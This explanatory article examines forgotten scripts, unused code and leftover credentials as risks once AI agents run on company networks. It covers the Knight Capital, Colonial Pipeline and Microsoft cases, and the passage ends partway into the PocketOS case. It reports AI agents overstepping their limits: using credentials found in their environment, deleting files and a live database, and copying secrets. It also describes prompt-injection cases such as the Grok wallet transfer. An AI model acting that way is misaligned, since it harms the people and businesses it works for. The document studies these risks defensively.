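# Undocumented legacy automation as an attack surface for autonomous AI agents

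## Forgotten automation, leftover credentials and AI agents

Legacy automation means the older scripts, scheduled jobs, program functions and control systems that still run, or still could run, without a person starting each action. Any organisation more than a few years old has some, for jobs such as moving payroll files, copying backups and opening valves. Much of it is still in place after the people who wrote it have left. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or a programming interface. Companies now run agents inside the same networks as the old automation, and intruders can bring their own. Either kind of agent may find and use a leftover script or a password that still works.

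Such leftovers are part of an organisation's attack surface, which is all the points where someone or something could gain unauthorised access to a system or misuse it. The problem is much older than AI. Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues write in *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) that billions of lines of COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, remain in production in finance, insurance, government and healthcare. The vast majority of those programs lack adequate comments, outside documentation or design specifications, and the original developers have often retired. The small jobs around a core banking system may also lack the budget and department that the system itself has.

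### One payment script

Suppose a wholesaler pays its suppliers through a file that its bank collects each night. An engineer on the finance systems team writes a script that runs at two in the morning, reads the approved invoices from the accounting database and writes them to a payment file in a folder on the payments server. Because the script runs unattended, it needs its own login. The engineer asks an administrator for a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person, and puts its password in a settings file next to the script. The password is a credential, as is any key or token that a system accepts as proof of the right to act.

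The first test fails because the account lacks permission to read one of the tables it needs. It is Thursday and the old process ends on Friday, so the administrator gives the account read access to the whole accounting database and write access to every folder on the payments server. The test then passes, and nobody revisits the permissions.

The engineer also writes a page of notes, which stays accurate for about a year, until the bank changes its file format and she updates the script but not the notes. A colleague in purchasing builds a weekly report on top of the payment file and tells no one. When the engineer takes a job elsewhere, the personnel department closes her email, collects her laptop and cancels her door pass. The service account is not in her name, so nobody has it on a list of accounts to close.

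Two years later the wholesaler buys an accounting package that produces its own payment files and saves them to the same folder. Someone turns off the old script's nightly schedule, which breaks the purchasing report. After a small row, everyone prefers to leave the script in place in case something else needs it. The settings file stays too, and the password still works on both systems.

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Layoff Aftershock No One Talks About* describes the same pattern in companies of every size, where employees leave but their keys, tokens and service accounts remain in the systems they built. Ownership is often unclear from the start. An article on DZone, a site for software developers, discusses whether such accounts belong to the identity team, IT or security. The article covers the 2025 list of machine-account risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.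 The first entry on that list is "improper offboarding", the failure to retire an account when it is no longer needed.

### Undocumented, orphaned, unused, unrevoked

By the end, four conditions apply to the wholesaler's script and its account. Each can occur without the others, though people often use the terms for them interchangeably.

| Condition | Meaning | An example with none of the other three |
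|---|---|---|
| Undocumented | No current record exists of what the system does, what depends on it and what it can reach | A backup job runs every night and its owner knows it by heart, but she has never written anything down |
| Orphaned | No person or team is responsible for it now | A stock-ordering job has an accurate manual and runs daily, but a reorganisation dissolved the team behind it |
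| Unused | Nothing calls on it in normal work | An old reporting program is still on the server; its team has a record of it and has disabled its account |
| Unrevoked | Access still works after the need for it has ended | A supplier's contract is over, yet its program logs in each night with a key that has a named owner and an entry in the register |

Dormant code is code that nobody uses any longer but that is still installed and can be started. A stale credential is one that still works after it is no longer needed, like the wholesaler's password.

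The payment script became undocumented, orphaned and unused at different times. It was undocumented from the day the bank changed its format, when it still had an owner and ran every night. It became orphaned when its owner left. It became unused only after the new package arrived, and nobody had withdrawn its access. Better notes or a new owner would not alone have removed that access. Cancelling the password would have, but without a record nobody could be sure what else would stop working. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, noted that withdrawing access immediately may severely disrupt the person using it.

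### What a system checks

When a program presents a credential, the receiving system checks whether the credential is valid, but not why it was issued. The clearest example is the bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the internet standard for using bearer tokens. A program obtains permission from a resource's owner, exchanges that permission for a token, and presents the token with its requests. The server validates the token before serving the request. The standard provides error codes for malformed requests, for expired or otherwise invalid tokens, and for tokens with insufficient privileges. It has no code for a valid token used by the wrong party or for the wrong purpose, because the server cannot detect either from the request.

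An ordinary password in a settings file works the same way. Some credentials also require the program to prove that it holds a secret cryptographic key. This helps against a thief who copies a token in transit, but much less against another program on the same machine with access to the same key.

Time limits on credentials help. The sample token in Jones and Hardt's standard lasts 3,600 seconds, whereas the wholesaler's password never expires. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that such fixed keys give persistent and often broad access, and machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1.

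A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. The standard rule for setting scope is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", because this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when a privilege may have been misused. The payment script needed only a few tables and one folder, but its account had access to more, so it broke the rule from the first Thursday. It broke the rule again when the job ended, because it kept its access when it no longer needed any.

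### Offices and machinery

Payment scripts run on office networks, but legacy automation also runs on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that monitor or run physical processes such as pumps, valves and power lines. Typical office components last three to five years, while OT components last 10 to 15 and some OT systems pass 20, according to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute. A plant often cannot restart a controller as readily as an office restarts a server. Operators have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, which delays security updates, and vendors no longer issue updates for some older systems. Many OT systems also lack encryption, error logging or password protection.

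Isolation used to compensate for much of this. OT systems ran on specialised hardware with their own communication protocols and had little contact with other systems. Low-cost standard networking has since replaced much of that, leaving OT systems with what NIST calls "significantly less isolation" from the outside world. A gateway, the device that joins one network to another, may now connect an office to a pumping station. Control engineers typically manage the plant side and IT staff the office side, so each group may assume that the other is responsible for the gateway.

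### What an agent can do with leftovers

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and one or more language models. The model makes the plan, a memory holds the results of earlier steps, and tools connect the agent to its surroundings. Some tools only retrieve information, such as a search or a file reader, while others change things by writing files, sending emails or running commands. The main difference from the nightly script is that an agent's model can choose each step based on the result of the last one, whereas the engineer fixed the script's steps in advance.

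Suppose such an agent is given the harmless task of finding out why the disk on the wholesaler's payments server is full. It can go through far more files than a person would have patience for. By reading the old script alongside the bank's manual for a discontinued format, it can work out that the script once used that format to move money. The settings file in the same folder contains a password, which the agent may try if it is refused access during its own task.

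Sometimes an agent does not need to search for credentials because it already has access to them. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, uses the term "ambient authority" for the credentials, network access and system rights that an agent inherits from the environment where it runs. Goel assumes that agents are "benign but fallible" and that infrastructure works as designed, and argues that harm can still follow without any software flaw. In an experiment with an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the agent used the command line in 40% of runs where reading and writing files would have been enough. In a scenario with secrets in its environment, it accessed them in every run. The experiment used one model and ten runs per scenario before any safeguards were added, so it shows that such behaviour is easy to produce, but not how common it is.

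Colombo and colleagues warn that a model can write a fluent, confident summary of old code that completely misinterprets what the program does for the business. Since there is usually no documentation to check the summary against, they have three different models summarise the same piece of COBOL, and another model judges how far the summaries agree. Agreement is useful evidence, though all three models can make the same mistake. The consequences of a mistake also depend on whose agent makes it. An intruder loses only a little time if their agent misreads ten scripts before getting one right, but a company may pay its suppliers twice if its own agent misreads one.

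### Three routes to harm

An attacker can run an agent on a machine they have already broken into and have it look for a way to the money. They can also steer the wholesaler's own agent by planting instructions in a document or web page it will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, uses an older term, "confused deputy", for cases where someone with few rights manipulates a trusted agent with many. The logs then look legitimate because they show a trusted identity doing things it has permission to do.

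An agent with a legitimate task can also exceed its authority without an attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a location that the researchers had marked as sensitive beforehand. In one scenario, the agent is asked to tidy a folder where an old-looking file holds the only copy of a set of live credentials. Three of the four coding agents the paper illustrates deleted the file.

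Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, three products that seldom ask before acting were overeager in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and its model. A fourth, which stops to ask before continuing, was overeager in 0.2% to 4.5%. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped when the prompt specified what it was allowed to touch, but did so in 17.1% of them when the prompt left this out. People seldom include such instructions in ordinary work.

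A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), generated scenarios adaptively to draw out the behaviour and found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks. In one of these tasks, a data migration, all four agent-model pairings shown copied live credentials into files they left behind. Both benchmarks show that a capable agent can finish its task correctly and still do damage along the way, but they contain deliberate traps, so their percentages don't measure how often this happens in real offices.

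Old automation can also misfire with no agent involved. If somebody restores the wholesaler's servers from an old backup, the nightly schedule comes back too, and the script sends the bank a file of invoices that the company has already paid.

The bank might receive the same file by any of these three routes. Catching the intruder, making the agent more cautious or deleting the schedule would each block only one route, but cancelling the service account's password would block all three.

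### What agents may change

Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned that "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" can supply some of the protection a computer system needs, but they held that the design of a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance. Forgotten automation has unintentionally depended on that ignorance for decades. A forgotten payment script was fairly safe because few people knew of it and working out what it did would have taken someone a tedious afternoon. If an agent can do the same reading with some computing time, much of that protection disappears. This also applies to well-meaning agents, which find the script without looking for it.

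On one view, the risk is not specific to AI agents, because the password would have worked for anyone at any time. Goel concludes that many of the risks come from excessive privilege rather than new kinds of vulnerability. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to handle agents within established cyber security, since AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, though they acknowledge that autonomy can amplify conventional risks.

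Kurtz and Krawiecka think that the old rules are not enough for agents, which need controls at least as demanding as those for privileged staff. An agent can pass credentials to other agents, and a series of individually authorised steps can add up to something that nobody approved. The official standards are unfinished. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is still soliciting comments for its project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence").

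Seven public cases from 2012 to 2026 are a rough test of the disagreement, although two predate autonomous AI agents. The question in the later cases is whether an agent found or understood something that a person would probably have missed, or went ahead where a person would have stopped to ask. If neither happened, the older explanation, that somebody failed to cancel a credential, may be enough.

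## Knight Capital, 2012: unused trading code runs again

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a stockbroker in New Jersey, sent millions of share orders that nobody had meant to place and lost more than $460 million. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares at the time. The orders came from a function in Knight's trading software that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier but never removed. No AI was involved. Most of what the public knows about the failure comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm.

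### How the old function came back

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to stock exchanges and other trading venues. It had to stop sending once the smaller orders added up to what the customer wanted. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, used a counter to track the shares traded and stopped when the total matched the customer's order.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the router's servers, where a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) could still start it. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved the counter to an earlier step in the router's sequence, so Power Peg could no longer check whether an order was complete. They did not retest Power Peg. The fault had no effect for the next seven years because no order started the code.

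In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. Its engineers wrote new router code to replace Power Peg and reused the old flag, so that setting it to "yes" would now start the new function. Over several days from 27 July, technicians copied the new code to the router's servers, but one technician missed one of the eight. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

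On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders in rapid sequence no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

Varma (*SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, jrvarma.in, 2013) blames the 2005 change most and the missed server least, arguing that a firm should test all code left in its systems, even code it no longer uses. That ranking makes sense because any firm that updates servers by hand will eventually miss one, and the damage then depends on what is still installed there. If its counter had been intact, Power Peg would probably have filled the customers' orders in an outdated way and stopped.

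### Forty-five minutes of trading

Power Peg handled 212 customer orders that morning. While trying to fill them, the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, according to the SEC's press release (2013). That is nearly 19,000 orders for each customer order, or about 1,500 a second. The settlement order mentions "millions" of orders and 4 million completed trades.

Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. When the orders stopped, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. The eventual loss averaged a little over $10 million for each of the 45 minutes, but it may not have built up evenly, since Knight still held these positions when the trading ended.

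Knight's trades also affected other investors, giving some worse prices and others better prices than they would otherwise have got. In 37 of the companies, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the share price moved by more than 10%.

### The warnings

Knight's systems had produced early warnings of the problem. At about 8:01 that morning, the router began processing a separate batch of orders for early trading, and an internal system started sending emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to work out what was wrong.

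Anyone who did open one of the emails could see the danger only by knowing that the function it named had been out of use for nine years and should no longer have been on any server. The word "disabled" may even have sounded reassuring. John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, asks in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* whether the system had sent such emails before and whether the recipients trusted them. The SEC's order answers neither question.

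When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account that temporarily held trades from several sources, including any that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account mixed these trades, staff could not quickly tell where the position was coming from. Their main monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, did not display each account's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

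### The repair

Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. According to the SEC, this made the problem worse, because customer orders arriving at those servers then started Power Peg there too.

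Engineers call this a rollback, meaning a return to the last version that worked. Teams often try one when something goes wrong after an update, and Allspaw asks whether anyone would be surprised to see it. The team also had an obvious reason to suspect the new code, since this was its first day of live use. But the old code had been safe only as long as no order carried the flag. The rollback restored that code while incoming orders still carried the flag, a combination that had never worked.

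Some people at Knight knew that Power Peg existed, because the plan for July was to delete it. They seem to have lacked a current record of what it would do if it started. Any description from 2003 would have been wrong after engineers moved the counter. Deleting the code earlier might not have been simple either, because an unused function can still contain a part that other software needs. According to the SEC, Knight's engineers changed Power Peg in 2005 so that they could use its counter in another application.

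Old code like this is therefore dangerous to repair as well as to run, because the person repairing it lacks the information needed to predict what the system will do after the change. An AI agent making the repair would lack the same information, and could roll back seven servers before anyone had time to object.

### The Market Access Rule

In November 2010, the SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, to prevent this kind of accident. It covers brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange. Some brokers had been letting customers trade under the broker's identity with no checks, a practice known as "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker took two minutes to notice, the program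 would have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight's router sent orders about one and a half times as fast for 45 minutes.

The SEC concluded that brokers must check orders before they reach the market. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to reject orders that would exceed a pre-set limit on credit or capital, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they appear to be duplicates. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

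By August 2012, most of the rule had applied to Knight for about a year. The SEC found gaps in Knight's compliance with every part of it relevant to that morning's events.

| What the rule requires | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would exceed a firm-wide capital limit | Position limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that could block an order |
| Reject mistaken or duplicate orders | Checks on orders before they entered the router, but no comparison of what went in with what came out |
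| Keep a written description of the controls | An incomplete document that left out one important trading desk until July 2012 |
| Review the controls at least yearly | Reviews that never considered a malfunction in the router or old code on its servers |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, without stating that it did comply |

The first gap was probably the most expensive. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The firm built up about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes. At that average pace, the account would have passed $2 million within a second and $200 million in under a minute and a half. A working limit would have stopped the orders even if nobody knew the Power Peg code existed.

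Knight had one price check, which kept an order within 9.5% of the best price on the market. It did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 customer orders were of that kind.

Varma doubts some of these charges. The two failures he considers the biggest, in 2003 and 2005, came before the rule existed. He also finds it absurd to expect every piece of code to repeat checks that earlier code has already made, just as no one expects every part of a website to ask for the password again. This is fair for most code inside a system, but the router was the last step before the market and created new orders of its own, so checks on the 212 incoming orders could not catch a fault that turned them into 4 million outgoing ones.

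Knight also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data for a weekend exercise and then kept quoting prices from that data on Monday morning, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for not asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its loss, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first under the market access rule. The rule does not mention unused code, so the SEC relied on the rule's general duty to manage risk when it faulted Knight for having no safeguard against old code starting up. The EU, by contrast, now has specific duties for old financial systems. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, still reports firms without reasonable limits on orders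 before they reach the market. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* also lists firms that cannot show which systems and controls their annual review covered.

### What the order can and cannot explain

Allspaw mainly objects to reading the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. A regulator compares what a firm did with what the rules required, and he thinks the SEC did that job well. An engineer who wants to prevent the next accident needs to know why each decision seemed sensible to the people who made it. Statements about what Knight "could have" done or "failed to" do not help with that, because they describe events that never happened.

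Allspaw also argues that knowing about the $460 million loss distorts the judgement. The rule requires "appropriate" limits and "reasonably designed" controls, and people tend to judge what was appropriate by the outcome. He points out that by this standard, Knight's controls were appropriate until the day before the accident, and asks whether anyone would think the same precautions poor if the firm had lost $1,000. In the United States, separate bodies regulate aviation and investigate its accidents, while the SEC does both for electronic trading.

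The gaps in the order support his view. The order does not explain why Knight's engineers saw no need to retest Power Peg after they moved the counter in 2005, or what made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code. It quotes nobody who worked on the router. Knight also agreed to the settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

A commenter signing as JC replied to Allspaw's post that hindsight had little to do with it, since the SEC had asked years before the incident for checks at the point where orders leave for the market. Allspaw answered that the rule was far from exact, and that ten trading firms would give ten different answers about what limit is "appropriate".

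JC has the stronger argument about the limits. Firms can disagree about the right figure, but no figure helps if the limit cannot stop a trading order. Allspaw is right about the human decisions, and the SEC's order is a poor basis for calling the technician careless. The SEC suggests that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the event. Perhaps it could have, but a second person might trust the same faulty list as the first. The SEC's order is much stronger evidence for the sequence of technical events and for which automatic checks were missing, and these matter most for old code elsewhere.

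### AI agents and old financial code

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of an AI agent setting off dormant trading or payment automation, but such incidents may have happened without being disclosed. The details of Knight's failure came out because it visibly moved share prices and led to an SEC case. A company whose agent ran an old payment job twice would probably ask its bank to return the money and not tell anyone else about the error.

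Several recent cases come close. In May 2026 a user of the social network X got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to post a message that a payment bot called Bankrbot treated as an instruction. Bankrbot sent the user cryptocurrency from a wallet assigned to Grok. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) puts the value at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, most of which was returned. According to Bankrbot's developer, an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but a rewrite left out that block. As at Knight, a software change had removed a safeguard, and nobody noticed until after money had been transferred. Unlike at Knight, an attacker caused the transfers and the payment system was in daily use.

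An agent can also lose money without an attacker or old code. In February 2026, an AI trading bot named Lobstar Wilde misread a stranger's request for a small donation and sent its entire holding of one cryptocurrency, worth $441,000, according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026).

India's cyber security agency, CERT-In, has warned of AI-assisted attacks that abuse trusted business workflows to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The word "trusted" suggests that the firms still used these workflows rather than having forgotten them.

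The closest match to Power Peg is in cryptocurrency, where programs called smart contracts hold money and move it automatically. A contract can stay online, with money in it, long after its developers lose interest. Security experts told DL News that AI has made it cheaper and faster to search old, poorly maintained contracts for flaws. In July 2026, the cryptocurrency project Secret Network lost $4.7 million to attackers who used AI tools to exploit ageing code, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026).

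In the attacks that DL News describes, people chose the targets and used AI to help them read the code. This supports the worry that obscurity no longer protects old software, but it does not show an agent finding a forgotten function by accident during ordinary work. Thieves also robbed abandoned contracts without any reported help from AI. Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) reports that Futureswap, a trading platform its developers seem to have abandoned, lost around $1 million in two attacks within about a month.

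## Colonial Pipeline, 2021: an unused remote-access account

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the US Gulf Coast to New York Harbor, shut down its entire 5,500-mile system after criminals locked the company's office computers and demanded money to unlock them. They had got in at least eight days earlier through an old remote-access account that nobody at Colonial was supposed to be using. Knight's unused code did nothing until an order happened to start it, but anyone with the right username and password could use Colonial's old account. Most of the public details come from Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, who testified to the Senate on 8 June and to the House of Representatives the next day.

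### The old login

Colonial's staff could work remotely through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection to the company's network. The earliest sign of the intrusion was a VPN login on 29 April, according to the *Prepared Statement* (2021) of Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated. The attackers used an employee's username and password with a "legacy VPN profile", an old remote-access configuration that did not require a one-time passcode.

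Colonial had therefore left both the remote-access profile and the employee's login in place. In his written *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), the chief executive described the profile as "not intended to be in use". Carmakal told the House committee that nobody believed the login was still active, as reported in TechTarget's *Mandiant Compromised Colonial Pipeline password was reused*. Cancelling the login or closing the profile would have blocked this way in. The passcode that Colonial required for its normal remote access would very probably have blocked it too.

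The password was long and complicated. Blount told senators that it was not a "Colonial 123" type of password, according to *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the hearing transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. A complicated password is harder to guess, but it gives no protection once someone has a copy.

Blount also told the senators that the old VPN was one "we could not see". Colonial had commissioned outside audits and periodic penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, but the tests had not found the VPN. The account was therefore unused, unrevoked and, in practice, undocumented. No senator asked who had been responsible for the account.

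Colonial had also postponed a voluntary security review by the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security. Blount attributed the delay to the pandemic and an office move. He doubted that the review would have found the VPN, because the reviewers use a questionnaire and do not access the company's systems. That answer was convenient for Colonial but plausible, since staff cannot report an account they do not know about.

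When Blount was asked what Colonial spent on cyber security each year, he replied that it had spent over $200 million on IT in five years. IT covers far more than security, so the figure doesn't show whether Colonial spent too little on security. Finding one old login may have depended less on the budget than on whether anyone was assigned to look for unused accounts.

### Where the password came from

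A month after the attack, Blount testified that Colonial was still trying to find out how the attackers had obtained the credentials. The best lead was that the employee had used the same password on another website. Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Colonial Pipeline CEO over ransomware payment* (2021) reports that Carmakal thought the hackers had probably got the password from such a site.

Carmakal was more cautious in an interview that appears in Governing's *Bad Password Gave Colonial Pipeline Hackers Access*. The password had turned up in a batch of leaked passwords on the dark web, but he was not certain that the attackers had found it there, and he thought investigators might never know. Investigators also could not establish how the attackers got the username.

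The attackers could have got the password from the leak, but the leak doesn't prove that they did. It also doesn't explain how they came to try the password on a VPN profile that Colonial itself had lost track of, which may have taken them ten minutes or several weeks. The case is therefore little help in estimating how much faster an AI agent would find a forgotten login, though it does show what can happen after someone finds one.

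### The shutdown in figures

The attackers belonged to or worked with DarkSide, a criminal service that supplied ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) for a share of the proceeds. Senator Gary Peters, who chaired the Senate committee, said the attackers copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours.

An employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m. on 7 May and told the control-room supervisor, who ordered the pipeline to stop. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and confirmed by 6:10 that the whole system was down. Blount put the time taken at about fifteen minutes, which is right for the shutdown itself but excludes the nearly one hour between finding the note and starting the shutdown.

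Colonial began returning all its lines to service on the evening of Wednesday 12 May, about five and a half days after stopping them. The *Hearing Statement of Chairman Bennie G. Thompson* (2021) rounds this up to "nearly a week". Staff were running some local lines by hand within hours of the shutdown.

Colonial normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, some 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. At that rate it would have moved roughly 550 million gallons during the stoppage, though the amount it failed to deliver was somewhat lower. The government let truck drivers work longer hours and carry heavier loads to make up some of the difference, but panic buying made the shortage worse. Blount told the Senate committee that people had filled garbage bags with petrol and fought in queues. Senator Josh Hawley said nearly 16,000 filling stations had no fuel, and Blount did not dispute the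 figure.

On the evening of the attack, Blount decided to negotiate, and on 8 May Colonial paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million. A month later the Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 of them, by then worth $2.3 million, according to *Colonial Pipeline Update* (Walker, 2021), a notice for water utilities. That was 85% of the bitcoins but only a little over half of the original dollar value, because the price of bitcoin had dropped by more than a third.

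The payment bought a decryption tool that Blount said worked "to some degree". Colonial also had good backups and ended up using them, but checking them took days. According to TechTarget, Blount explained that the company did not know whether the backups were safe when it decided to pay. In the week of the Senate hearing, Colonial was still restoring seven finance systems it had lost on the morning of the attack.

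### Why Colonial stopped a working pipeline

Colonial shut down the pipeline that morning because staff did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread, and could not rule out that it had reached the pipeline's operational technology (OT). Blount said they wanted to keep the ransomware out of the control systems "if it had not already" got in. When Hawley pressed him, he told the Senate committee that even a one percent chance of a breach there would have justified the shutdown. By the time of the hearings, investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the OT systems.

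Companies separate their OT from their office networks so that trouble in one does not reach the other, as Carmakal explained to the House. In an emergency, operators need to know that the separation works, which requires knowing every connection between the two sides. By Blount's own account, Colonial probably could not tell for days whether the separation worked. The company had just learned of a way into its network that it had not known about, so it had little reason to trust what it believed about the rest of the network. Afterwards it hired Dragos, an industrial security firm, partly to strengthen the separation.

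Colonial also needed some of its office IT systems to run the pipeline normally. Blount testified that work in the first week concentrated on the IT systems required for a safe restart. An attack confined to office IT systems could therefore keep fuel from moving.

The supervisor had to decide whether to shut down the pipeline before anyone knew who the attackers were or what they wanted, and the company had crews check it for physical damage. The shutdown may look like an overreaction in hindsight, because DarkSide did not usually go after control systems. But other intruders may be more interested in the machinery. At a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in 2026, a language model identified an industrial gateway for the attackers. Colonial had a clear rule letting any employee stop work if safety was in doubt, whereas Knight kept trading while its engineers looked for the fault.

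### Running the pipeline by hand

The length of the shutdown also depended on how well Colonial could operate without its computers. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the US pipeline safety regulator, had looked into this before the attack, when it inspected the company's control-room procedures and records in New Jersey, Louisiana, North Carolina and Georgia between January and November 2020. It told Colonial about alleged failings shortly afterwards, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company*.

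In May 2022, PHMSA issued a formal notice of several probable violations and proposed penalties of $986,400. One was a probable failure to plan and prepare adequately for shutting down and restarting the pipeline manually, which PHMSA alleged had contributed to the national effects of the 2021 shutdown. The findings were preliminary, and the notice did not impose the penalties.

Blount's testimony lends the allegation some support. He told the Senate committee that staff had run small parts of the pipeline by hand and had discussed doing the same for all of it, but the operations team concluded that repairing the IT systems would be quicker. Manual operation was the fallback for a computer failure, but it too depended on knowledge that was leaving the company. Many of the people who had once run such pipelines manually had retired or were about to, and Colonial relied on the last of them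 that week.

None of this proves that better preparation would have brought the fuel back sooner. The operations team was comparing an IT repair with manual operation, given whatever preparation Colonial had done by May 2021. A company with practised crews and current instructions might have chosen manual operation, or might still have found 5,500 miles of pipeline too much to run by hand.

### Microsoft's old test account

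Microsoft, one of the world's largest suppliers of login and security software, had a similar problem two and a half years later. Microsoft (2024) disclosed that a Russian state group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard, had entered through an old account in a test environment in late November 2023. The group read some corporate email, including messages from the accounts of senior leaders and security and legal staff, before Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024. It seems to have wanted to find out what Microsoft knew about it. Microsoft found no product flaw behind the attack and said the group had reached a very small percentage of its corporate email accounts.

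Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked in *Microsoft Executives Hacked* (2024) how a test account could have access to executives' email. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) gives most of the answer. The account had no second login factor, and the attackers used it to reach an old test application that still had elevated access to the company's live corporate systems. Microsoft does not explain why a test application had such access or who was responsible for it. The payment script's account in the opening example also had permissions far beyond its job, but the test application's permissions extended from a test environment into live systems.

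Microsoft adds that its current rules would require a second factor if the same team set up the test environment today. Colonial required one for normal remote access. Both companies had the right rule but had not applied it to everything already running. Microsoft promised to apply current standards to its old systems immediately, even where this disrupted business processes. But a review that covers only the accounts people remember will miss some of the riskiest ones.

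Neither company reported any use of AI by the attackers. At Colonial, criminals halted the largest fuel pipeline in the United States through one login that should have been disabled, and there was no sign that they had touched the pipeline's controls. At Microsoft, attackers used an old account and an old application to get into executives' email. Stale access could therefore cause serious harm before AI agents were in common use.

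## PocketOS, 2026: a coding agent uses an old token

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent had been doing a routine job in a test environment. It deleted the database in nine seconds, using a token that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses. The token was in a file that the company's own agent could read, whereas the criminals at Colonial had to get hold of a password from outside.

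Most of the public details come from two interested parties. Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day, while still trying to recover his data. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, replied the following week with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post by its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two men agree on what the agent did but differ over the token and the backups. Neither account includes the agent's session log.

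### From Friday afternoon to Monday

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It encountered a credential mismatch, which Crane does not describe further, and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a block of storage.

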